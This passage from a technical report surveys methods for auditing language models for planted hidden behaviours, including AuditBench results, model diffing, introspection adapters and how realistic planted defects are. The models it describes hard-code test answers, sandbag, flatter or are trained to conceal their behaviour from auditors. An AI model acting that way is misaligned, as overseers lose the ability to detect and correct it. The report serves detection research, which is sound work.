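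One configuration is plain chat, and each of the others adds a single tool. Four of these are black-box tools:

- *Prefilling* lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply.
- User persona sampling works as in the earlier game.
- *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
- Petri, an automated auditor, supplies summaries of conversations it has already held with the target.

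Three more configurations are *scaffolded* versions of the first three tools, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

The five white-box tools are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of *steering*, in which the tester adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. One vector is supposed to make the model more honest, and the other comes from prefilled replies that drew out confessions.

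| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Plain chat was often enough for behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. Petri did worse overall but found different behaviours. With Petri, the agent identified the model that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with plain chat. It identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 audits with Petri and 60 with plain chat. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, so they were a poor match for many of the behaviours.

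Each audit allows ten guesses, so an agent that knew the 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed in 71 percent of audits without using any tool. The investigator doesn't know the behaviours, but a tool's designers may, and they could tune the tool to find them. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to adjust their tools. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would report one that isn't there.

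### Different results for the same behaviours

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The table shows their reported results for each combination. The last column compares the average of the five white-box tools with plain chat.

| Planted with | Trained against confession with | Average over tools | Scaffolded text completion | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
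| Documents | SFT | 51.3% | 86.6% | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | – | 82.6% | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | – | – | Little change |
| Transcripts | KTO | 22.2% | – | −3.8 points |

Scaffolded text completion works very well on document models, with rates of 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups. Its overall rate across all four groups is 58.0 percent. Since each group contains 14 models, this implies an average of only about 31 percent on the two groups of transcript models. The difference is probably because a document model can continue raw text with more of the kind of document it was trained on, which may describe the behaviour outright, while transcript training provides no such documents. On the transcript models with KTO, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

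Every hidden behaviour in AuditBench is a data defect, because it entered through fine-tuning examples. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about weight defects or input defects, but it shows how much a tool's success can vary among defects from one source. The behaviours are the same in all four rows of the table, yet the average success rate on the easiest models is more than twice that on the hardest. A tester who had planted the behaviours only through documents would have concluded that scaffolded text completion catches most data defects.

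The white-box results vary just as much from model to model. For the document version with SFT of the model that criticises AI legislation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with plain chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and regulation. But no white-box tool helped with the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Scaffolded user persona sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document version with SFT and 14 of 16 of the transcript version.

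### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by running it on fixed prompts and having a language model judge whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One example is the model that hard-codes test answers. The sparse autoencoder returned features directly related to this behaviour, such as the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. To use this clue, the agent would have had to suspect cheating on tests, then give the model a problem with no solution and inspect the code. Instead, it asked general questions about puzzles and programming, and usually missed the behaviour. The judge's task was easier because it already knew the hidden behaviour and only had to recognise evidence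 for it.

Some agents barely used their tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used that tool. This helps explain why the scaffolded version, which writes and runs varied prompts itself, did so much better.

Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made models admit to misconduct they had not learned, and the agent then investigated these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with plain chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

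Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a more capable agent might close part of this gap. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a similar problem with a stronger model. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake, and asked whether a specific change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. They had already tried each change on the target model, so they knew the answer.

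Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve the predictions. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The task differed from AuditBench's because the transcript already showed the behaviour and the agent only had to explain it. Still, the result suggests that a better agent won't help much if the tool's output lacks the necessary information.

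### Later tools on the same models

Honesty steering was the worst tool in the AuditBench comparison, but an improved version did much better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used new pairs of contrasting texts to find the honesty vector and applied it differently. With this version, the agent found 83 to 91 percent of the behaviours in the document models, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original tool and 42 to 44 percent without steering. The original tool's poor result therefore doesn't show that honesty steering fails in general. The experiment didn't include the harder transcript models.

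*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the fine-tuned model with its original. One of its two methods takes the difference between their weights and keeps only the strongest of the simple pieces that make it up:

ΔW ≈ σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ

Petrowitsch and colleagues used only the first term of the sum. The idea is that fine-tuning concentrates the hidden behaviour in this term, so discarding the others isolates the behaviour. The method greatly improved results on document models but did little better than the baseline on transcript models.

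The second method works on the models' outputs, favouring words that the suspect model scores higher than the reference model does. This can reveal words that normal sampling would almost never produce. It matched the first method's performance and also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety-related prompt as the reference.

Another approach is to train models to describe their own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started with about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. They then trained one small adapter to work with all of them, by minimising

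−E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here M is the original weights, Δᵢ is the change that planted behaviour i, and A is the adapter. x is a question about the model's behaviour, y is the correct description, and E is the average over copies and questions. Only A changes during training, so the same adapter has to work for every copy. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. To audit a new fine-tuned version of the same model, the auditor attaches the adapter and asks the model about its behaviour.

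With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 percent of audits, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool. That comparison seems to have used the models from before the KTO correction. On the corrected models, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0 percent, so the adapter may have little or no lead.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried adapters on models from the two earlier games. On the open replication of the hidden-objective model, the adapter drew out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the objective that connected them. On the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0 percent of the answers mentioned some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This difference is useful, but a single answer would be weak evidence. The adapter also has a high false-alarm rate. When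 the researchers attached it to the original Llama, it often reported behaviours from its own training set that Llama didn't have.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look at how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They train it on obvious examples of the behaviour but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. They then calculate

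R = (strength of the behaviour after training a fraction p) / (strength after training all of them)

A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere, so its R should be higher. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues tried this on smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. They screened 13 and kept the 7 that clearly showed their hidden behaviour. The training examples were related to each model's hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For example, for the model that criticises AI legislation, they used answers that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. All seven learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the researchers updated 10 to 20 percent of the trainable parameters.

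The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit, but they did test it on a fault that nobody had planted. Another group's large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the trainable parameters updated, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

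## Checking that planted defects resemble real ones

Most catch rates so far come from defects that testers planted, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on a small, uniform set of examples. Real defects seldom arise that way. The flattery in GPT-4o, for instance, came from an update that changed several things at once. If brief training on one subject leaves its own marks, a tool may detect those marks and miss a real defect that lacks them. Its score would then show only that someone had recently fine-tuned the model on that subject.

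### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports such marks in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The study examined 33 fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, from invented documents. Others gave risky financial advice, hid a secret word, or had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

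The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

Fine-tuning changed the models even where its subject didn't come up, since δ contained information about that subject. The researchers could translate δ into words such as "culinary" for a cake model. When they added a multiple of δ to the activations of the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cat coffee".

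They then gave these results to an investigator agent. With up to five prompts of its own, the agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to δ did so for 39 percent.

δ was much less useful for auditing other kinds of training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none, and more realistic specialist training left weaker ones. When the researchers compared some of the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, so that δ included the effects of both chat training and fine-tuning, the agent still identified the narrow subject about as well. A tool that reads δ could therefore perform very well on these models but find little in a model whose defect arose during ordinary training.

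Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always being ready for cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the original model's value:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Suppose an activation has two components and δ points along the first. If the original model's activation is (2, 5) and the fine-tuned model's is (6, 7), replacing the fine-tuned model's first component with the original's gives (2, 7). This replacement made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting. The third was sensitive to replacement in any direction, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

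Adding 4,000 ordinary passages to the 40,000 training documents substantially weakened the traces. With 40,000 passages added, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the fine-tuning. But one of the models also learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was mixed in. A weaker defect is harder to find anyway, so a fair test has to keep the strength of the behaviour constant.

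### One behaviour, seven ways of planting it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with 61 models built from two small language models of about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless behaviours: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often.

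Three of their methods were transcript training, synthetic-document training and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour one over the other. The researchers used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six variants. For the seventh, more realistic variant, they wrote the behaviour into the original preference pairs for OLMo 2, one of the two base models, and reran that stage of training. The model then learned the behaviour along with everything else it learns at that stage. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers have published its training data.

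The researchers also made 96 "students" by distillation, which here means training a clean model on another model's answers. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, to avoid subliminal learning.

The audits used activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for the effect of later layers. In the main tests, all four tools could compare the suspect model with the original model. The table shows how often an investigator identified the behaviour from an activation oracle's answers.

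| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Rerun of the original preference stage | 10.8% |
| Student of a transcript-trained model | 28.9% |
| Student of a document-trained model | 21.7% |
| Student of a model fine-tuned with DPO | 6.0% |
| Student of a model from the rerun stage | 4.8% |

The students averaged 16.3 percent overall. Both oracles and steering had their lowest or second-lowest scores in the rerun stage in nearly every comparison, although the logit lens did relatively well on that stage's Italian-food model.

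Mixing in unrelated data hid the behaviour less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. Across eight comparisons using oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two, made it clearly easier in two, and had little effect in four. Submarine models were also harder to read when trained on newly generated examples than when trained on existing ones. Changing the order of the examples made little difference for the one behaviour tested, so the gaps between methods are probably not due to chance.

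The ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour and the base model, so testers can't apply a fixed discount to results from an easy method. They also can't assume that a harder model is more realistic. Rerunning the preference stage imitates one way a real defect could arise, but the case for distillation is less direct. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students learn from a teacher's ordinary-sounding answers and so avoid the odd style of the original fine-tuning data. That would remove an artefact of planting, but the study has no natural defect to compare the result with.

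### When planting damages the model

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make its defect harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a good test model:

- It shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and rarely when it is absent.
- It keeps the original model's general abilities, which they measure with a knowledge test (MMLU) and a test of conversation (MT-Bench).
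- Its output looks natural. A judge should do no better than chance at telling its written reasoning from the original's, and words decoded from δ should not reveal the behaviour.

They applied these criteria to 19 of the OLMo models from the previous study. The logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their abilities. How much it revealed had a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge test, 0.61 with the conversation test and 0.58 with the naturalness of the reasoning. In one pair of cake models, both showed the planted behaviour about 71 percent of the time, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. The logit lens turned up relevant words more often in the other model.

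A second collection, Pando, consists of models with a hidden rule for making a decision, such as whether to buy a car. Its creators had trained some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", and these gave no reasons even when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models with DPO, which restored much of their conversational ability and made their reasoning more natural. Results from the logit lens tended to improve most on models whose general abilities had improved most.

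Narrow training can thus leave a trace that makes a tool look better than it is, or cause damage that makes it look worse. The balance between these effects varied even among the researchers' own 163 models, which they made by planting medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. Among models that favoured low doses for Asian patients, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models that favoured diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation (−0.40). These are correlations, so damage may not be the cause.

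Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data. Their medical models had almost no readable trace in δ before mixing, and mixing made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1 percent of the reasoning was written as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model. A tester should therefore measure the traces first and mix in other data only if the traces need fixing.

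They recommend moving the weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted

With q = 1 the planted model is unchanged, and with q = 0 the defect is gone. In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it fell below the researchers' threshold only when q was 0.6 or less. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning both moved closer to the original model's.

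### A checklist for planted defects

The numbers below come from these researchers' results or from simple statistics. They are reasonable targets, but meeting them doesn't prove that a planted defect resembles a natural one.

1. *Match the strength of the behaviour.* On held-out prompts, Szablewski and colleagues kept nearly all versions of a behaviour within 6 percentage points of the version from the rerun preference stage. AuditBench has no such matching, so some of the differences between its training methods may come from stronger or weaker behaviour.

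2. *Measure leakage into untriggered contexts.* The directly trained models in the same study showed the behaviour in an average of 0.14 percent of unrelated answers, and in no more than 1.0 percent for any model. The baseline rate for models without the planted behaviour was 0.02 percent. The researchers also had a language model read ordinary answers and guess what was odd about them. It did moderately well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left those out of their main results.

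3. *Test general ability.* Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their corrected AuditBench models, which kept an average of 95.4 percent of the original's performance at following instructions. Even so, the models sometimes invented facts about themselves or wandered off topic. Testers should also ask the same question several times. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuned model organisms often contradicted themselves, while frontier models rarely did.

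4. *Include sound models trained the same way.* Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. For each, they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Ten standard attempts to draw out the behaviour produced apparent leaks at indistinguishable rates from the defective models and the controls. The number of controls matters too. A tool that flags none of 30 sound models could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 percent. With 60 sound models, the limit falls to about 5 percent.

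5. *Vary the training recipe.* A broad test would include documents, transcripts, preference pairs and distilled students, on more than one base model. Training against confession should vary as well, for the reason below.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that trains a student from the suspect model and then questions the student. Students of AuditBench's KTO models confessed much less often than students of its SFT models. The tendency to conceal may pass to the student faster than knowledge of the behaviour does. Another possible reason, which the paper favours, is that KTO models have less knowledge of their own behaviour to pass on. If so, a KTO model may be hard to audit because it can't describe its defect, not because it hides it well. A tester who used only KTO models could confuse this lack of knowledge with concealment.

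### Artificial bugs in ordinary software

Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. In *mutation testing*, they make small changes to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and count how many of these artificial bugs their tests catch. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) compared artificial bugs with 357 real ones that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Sets of tests that caught more artificial bugs also tended to catch more real ones, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code each set ran. But about a quarter of the real bugs had no good counterpart among the usual kinds of artificial bug.

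This is encouraging for planted defects in general, but it doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. A mutation and a typical software bug are both small mistakes in readable code, but a language model fine-tuned on 40,000 invented documents may have little in common with one that picked up the same behaviour by accident. Just and colleagues also had a large archive of real bugs with known repairs, whereas developers have traced few defects in AI models so thoroughly.

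### Natural trojans

TrojAI partly compares planted faults with accidental ones. Reese and colleagues give an example of a natural trojan in a satellite image classifier that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. The classifier may label a military base with a soccer field as a school, and an army could build a soccer field on its base to cause this error.

The evaluation team suspected that such weaknesses might cause false alarms. They took each research team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged. These models made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models in nine rounds and 1 to 3 percent in the other three. In some rounds, the flagged models had undergone heavier adversarial training than other clean models. In another, half of them were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held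 in every round, and the analysis did not establish that these models had natural weaknesses.

The evaluation team then looked for weaknesses directly in a round of traffic-sign classifiers, optimising patches to change each model's answer as often as possible. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5 to 15 percent of a sign's area, like the planted triggers. Some of these worked more than 80 percent of the time on backdoored models, but often because the search had rediscovered the effect of a planted trigger. When the team excluded such cases, clean and backdoored models gave similar results, and none of these small patches worked more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

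Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores. This evidence is limited, because only 1 of the 108 clean models in that round was misjudged by at least half the teams, which left hardly any shared false alarms for natural weaknesses to explain. The difference in strength still matters to anyone applying TrojAI's results to accidental faults, because a detector built to find triggers that almost always work may miss a shortcut that works half the time.

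The evaluation team also proposed a way to measure natural weaknesses without searching for patches. It compares a model's error rates on images of the same class that differ in some incidental feature, such as cloud cover:

S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates on images with and without the feature, n and n′ are the numbers of images in those two groups, and p* is the error rate for both groups combined. If a model misclassifies 30 of 100 cloudy images and 20 of 100 clear ones, S is about 1.6, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With the same error rates and 1,000 images in each group, S is about 5.2, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

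The team tried this on a classifier trained on a public collection of more than a million satellite images. For military facilities, the error rate for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed sharply from the rate at other times, with an S of −14.3. The time of day may not be the cause, since it might be correlated with the region pictured. The team had also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result. They left it to future work to test whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

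### Finding defects that nobody planted

The most direct check is to try a tool on a released model with a natural defect. Kane and colleagues tried theirs on Gemma 3 27B, which other researchers had found to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. They used their partial fine-tuning method to train Gemma on examples of distressed answers. Updating 15 to 25 percent of a small adapter's parameters was enough to produce about as much distress as updating all of them. Two comparison models without the known tendency, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, needed a larger percentage.

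Gemma also needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress than to learn two unrelated habits, answering English questions in Greek and filling its answers with references to birds. So the method can respond to a tendency that nobody planted. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they compared too few models and behaviours to estimate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate.

Other audits start without a known defect. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, used automated methods to draw out more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour from language models. Kane and colleagues later used one of these patterns, the false claims of having run code, as a test case. Such a catalogue gives testers natural examples, but it doesn't show how many defects the search missed. It also doesn't identify causes, so testers would still have to trace each pattern to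 its source before sorting it.

Real defects can also be found in users' conversations. OpenAI has language models review millions of them for misbehaviour. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's published rules for its models. Some of the problems the reviewing models reported seemed imperceptible to users, which makes them harder to confirm.

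Confirmation matters because a review of transcripts can turn up many oddities that are not stable defects. Besides the imaginary user replies, Sheshadri and colleagues flagged other strange behaviour in their AuditBench transcripts. They tried to reproduce it by generating about 17,000 new responses from the affected models, and it appeared in fewer than 1 percent of them.

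## Scoring tools by source and by other groupings

A tester needs realistic defective models, sound ones for comparison, and a rule for deciding when a tool has succeeded. Earlier tests used very different rules. TrojAI's detectors only had to return a probability that a model had a backdoor, while AuditBench's agent had to describe a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses.

### What counts as a catch

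Idahl and colleagues describe four ways in which researchers had scored explanations:

- People see a faulty model's predictions and explanations, and have to say what is wrong and whether they would trust it.
- People see a faulty model and a sound one with similar accuracy, and have to choose the better one.
- People suggest corrections, and the researchers measure how much the model improves.
- The researchers plant faulty training examples and count how many the method uncovers.

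These tasks aren't equally hard. Someone can pick the sound model out of two without knowing what is wrong with the other, and can name a fault without knowing how to fix it. A tool's catch rate can therefore fall but not rise as the scoring rule gets stricter, from flagging the model to describing the defect to identifying its source. A tester who wants to know whether source is a useful basis for sorting should record all three rates. Few of the tests described so far scored whether the tool identified the source.

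Descriptions also need a judge, and a lenient judge will accept some lucky guesses. Szablewski and colleagues used two judges for their activation oracles, one that required only the right topic and one that checked details. To measure accidental matches, they had the judge for the submarine topic score descriptions of the cake and Italian-food models. At one layer, the upper limit on accidental matches was 3.6 percent for the cake models and 6.4 percent for the Italian-food models. At a later layer, it was zero. This kind of baseline is even more necessary when a rule accepts any of ten guesses, because each guess is another chance to match by accident.

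A tool's catch rate also depends on how long the auditor may look, so the rate means little unless that limit is reported with it. Idahl and colleagues distinguish a tool's effectiveness from its efficiency, which is how quickly a person can use it to find the fault. Their film-review decoy affected fewer than 3.3 percent of examples. Even if an explanation exposed the decoy in every affected review, an auditor who read ten random reviews would have at most a 29 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 90 to reach 95 percent.

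### How 54 people judged five models

In their 2020 user study, Adebayo and colleagues scored heat maps by whether people would approve a model for sale. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent reported some machine learning experience. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps. They rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

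The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and there were five conditions:

- a sound classifier of ten breeds;
- a classifier trained with every label randomised, a much cruder defect than the 10 percent of flipped labels in the heat-map experiment;
- a classifier with a reset top layer;
- the sound classifier, shown breeds it had not learned;
- a classifier trained with each breed on its own background, such as Chihuahuas on blue sky and beagles in a canyon.

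Participants rejected the models with random labels, a reset layer or unfamiliar breeds, mainly because the breed names were wrong. With random labels, the median rating was 1 or 2 for every kind of map. They were much less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, median | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sound, mean | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
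| Relies on background, median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Relies on background, mean | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

The maps did show the fault. For each of the three kinds of map, most participants said it had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The typical participant caught the defect with gradient or SmoothGrad maps if a rating of 2 counts as a rejection, but missed it with all three kinds if only a 1 counts.

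With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the defective model scored 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one, so people did distinguish the two to some extent. With integrated gradients it scored slightly higher, so a company choosing between the models by those ratings would have picked the defective one.

The study can't show how much the maps themselves contributed, because every condition included one, though the 2022 follow-up included people who saw no explanation. The study's pictures for the background model also looked different because the dogs were on replaced backgrounds, which may have put some people off.

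A defect's source does not predict these results well. Random labels and planted backgrounds are both data defects, but people firmly rejected the model trained on random labels and hesitated over the one trained on planted backgrounds. The three models they rejected had defects from three different sources, but all three gave visibly wrong answers. The background model was tested on the same backgrounds it had learned, so its answers would mostly have been right.

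Idahl and colleagues make a similar distinction, and see explanations as a way to find models that are right for the wrong reasons. At least for human reviewers, whether a defect shows up in ordinary answers seems to matter more than where it came from.

### Two tools with the same average

Separate scores for each source can still show differences that an average hides. Suppose a tester plants 20 defects from each source and tries two hypothetical tools on all 60 models.

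| Defects | Tool A catches | 95% interval | Tool B catches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 10 of 20 | 30–70% |
| Weight | 2 of 20 | 3–30% | 10 of 20 | 30–70% |
| Input | 10 of 20 | 30–70% | 10 of 20 | 30–70% |
| All | 30 of 60 | 38–62% | 30 of 60 | 38–62% |

The intervals show which true catch rates are reasonably compatible with each result. They use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent:

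(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of models and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

Both tools catch half of the defects overall, but they are not equivalent for a buyer. Tool A's intervals for data and weight defects are far apart, so the difference between its catch rates for the two is very unlikely to be chance. If 80 percent of a company's defects came from data and 10 percent from each of the other sources, tool A would catch 78 percent of them. If 80 percent came from damaged weights and 10 percent from each of the others, it would catch 22 percent. Tool B would catch 50 percent in both cases. The overall average therefore depends partly on how many defects of each kind the tester planted.

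Twenty models per class is enough to detect a difference as large as tool A's, but not a modest one. A tool that caught 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate of 35 or 65 percent. With 100 models, a 90 percent catch rate would have an interval of 83 to 94 percent.

Tool B's even scores show only that its success doesn't vary with source. It might still catch every model that flatters its users and miss every one that underperforms on purpose. If the tester had planted equal numbers of both defects through each source, sorting by source would hide that pattern, just as the overall average hid tool A's.

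### When most models are sound

Catch rates also say little about how far to trust an alarm. That depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common defects are:

share of alarms that are correct = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of models that are defective, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose 5 percent of models are defective and a tool has a catch rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Among 1,000 models, it correctly flags 25 of the 50 defective ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones, so 25 of its 120 alarms are correct, or about one in five. In a benchmark where half the models are defective, as in TrojAI, five out of six of the same tool's alarms would be correct.

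Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more defects. Catching every defect would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 34 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to 72 percent.

The same calculation applies to Zeng and colleagues' tests of edited checkpoints. Their weight detector caught 91 percent of edited models and wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean ones. If 5 percent of the models on a website had such edits, about one in three of the detector's alarms would be correct. GPT-6 Astra caught 73 percent of edited models and wrongly flagged one of 103 clean ones, so about four in five of its alarms on the same website would be correct. But that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5 percent, in which case only about two in five would be correct.

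How informative an alarm is also depends on the defect's source. Tool A catches only 10 percent of weight defects. If its false-alarm rate were also 10 percent, it would flag models with damaged weights as often as sound ones, so an alarm would be no evidence of damaged weights.

π is hard to estimate in practice, partly because it depends on what counts as a defect. Chowdhury and colleagues found more than 1,300 patterns, which suggests that almost any language model has some odd habit, but far fewer models may have a fault that could do serious harm. An alarm that is correct one time in five is still worth investigating if the loss from missing the defect would be more than about five times the expense of the investigation.

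### Rival ways of grouping defects

Testers could instead group defects by the behaviour they produce, the harm they do, or whether someone caused them on purpose. They could also group them by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they arose, an approach associated with Suresh and Guttag. Tests could be grouped by the access a tool needs, such as prompts only, the weights, or the training data as well. The table gives a rough judgement of each grouping.

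| Grouping | Can testers assign a case? | Does it cover every case? | Does it predict which tools work? | Does it point to a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Often, by substitution | No | Partly | Yes |
| Behaviour | Yes, once someone has seen it | Only observed failures | Often | Rarely |
| Harm | Only for a given use | Only faults that hurt someone | Probably not | No, but it sets priorities |
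| Intent | Seldom | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Life-cycle stage | With good records | Nearly | Untested | Yes |
| Access | Yes, before the audit | Yes | It rules some out | No |

Access is the easiest to assign, since auditors know what access they have before they begin. Behaviour is also fairly easy, although people can describe the same conduct differently. For example, one AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents read summaries that plainly described this growing enthusiasm, but mistook it for flattery and missed the hidden behaviour.

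Scoring tools by source is harder because developers have to run substitutions, and the results can be misleading when a failure has several causes. Researchers also use different labels. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) sorts backdoors into input-based, weight-based, inference-based and agent-based attacks. Its input-based group includes attacks that plant triggers in training text, which this report classes as data defects. Pooling results from different papers by label would therefore mix up the sources.

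Intent is often impossible to determine from the model alone, as natural trojans show. Harm depends on the application. A classifier that relies on image backgrounds may be a nuisance in a photo album but dangerous in a hospital.

Grouping by intent covers every case in principle, since a defect is either deliberate or not. The 2020 scheme by Adebayo and colleagues covers only bugs that people create unintentionally, and it has no clear place for a wrong reward, a hidden behaviour in the architecture or a fault in the serving code. Grouping by life-cycle stage can include all of these, because a tester can add a stage for each step where something may go wrong. Grouping by behaviour leaves out defects that have not yet caused a visible failure, which many audits exist to find.

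Grouping defects by source or life-cycle stage is clearly the most useful for repair. The two Anthropic faults both put foreign text into English answers, but one required new training data and the other required a change to the servers.

Behaviour can still suggest how to contain a failure. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys attacks that make a model slow or expensive to run. One attack prevents a language model from ending its answer. An attacker can plant it by poisoning the training data or flipping bits in the weights, and a filter on user input would not detect it. But a limit on answer length, enforced outside the model, stops the output even if nobody knows how the fault got in. The survey concludes that the route of entry determines which defences can detect an attack, while the bottleneck it exploits determines which controls can limit it. Removing the fault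 may still require costly retraining.

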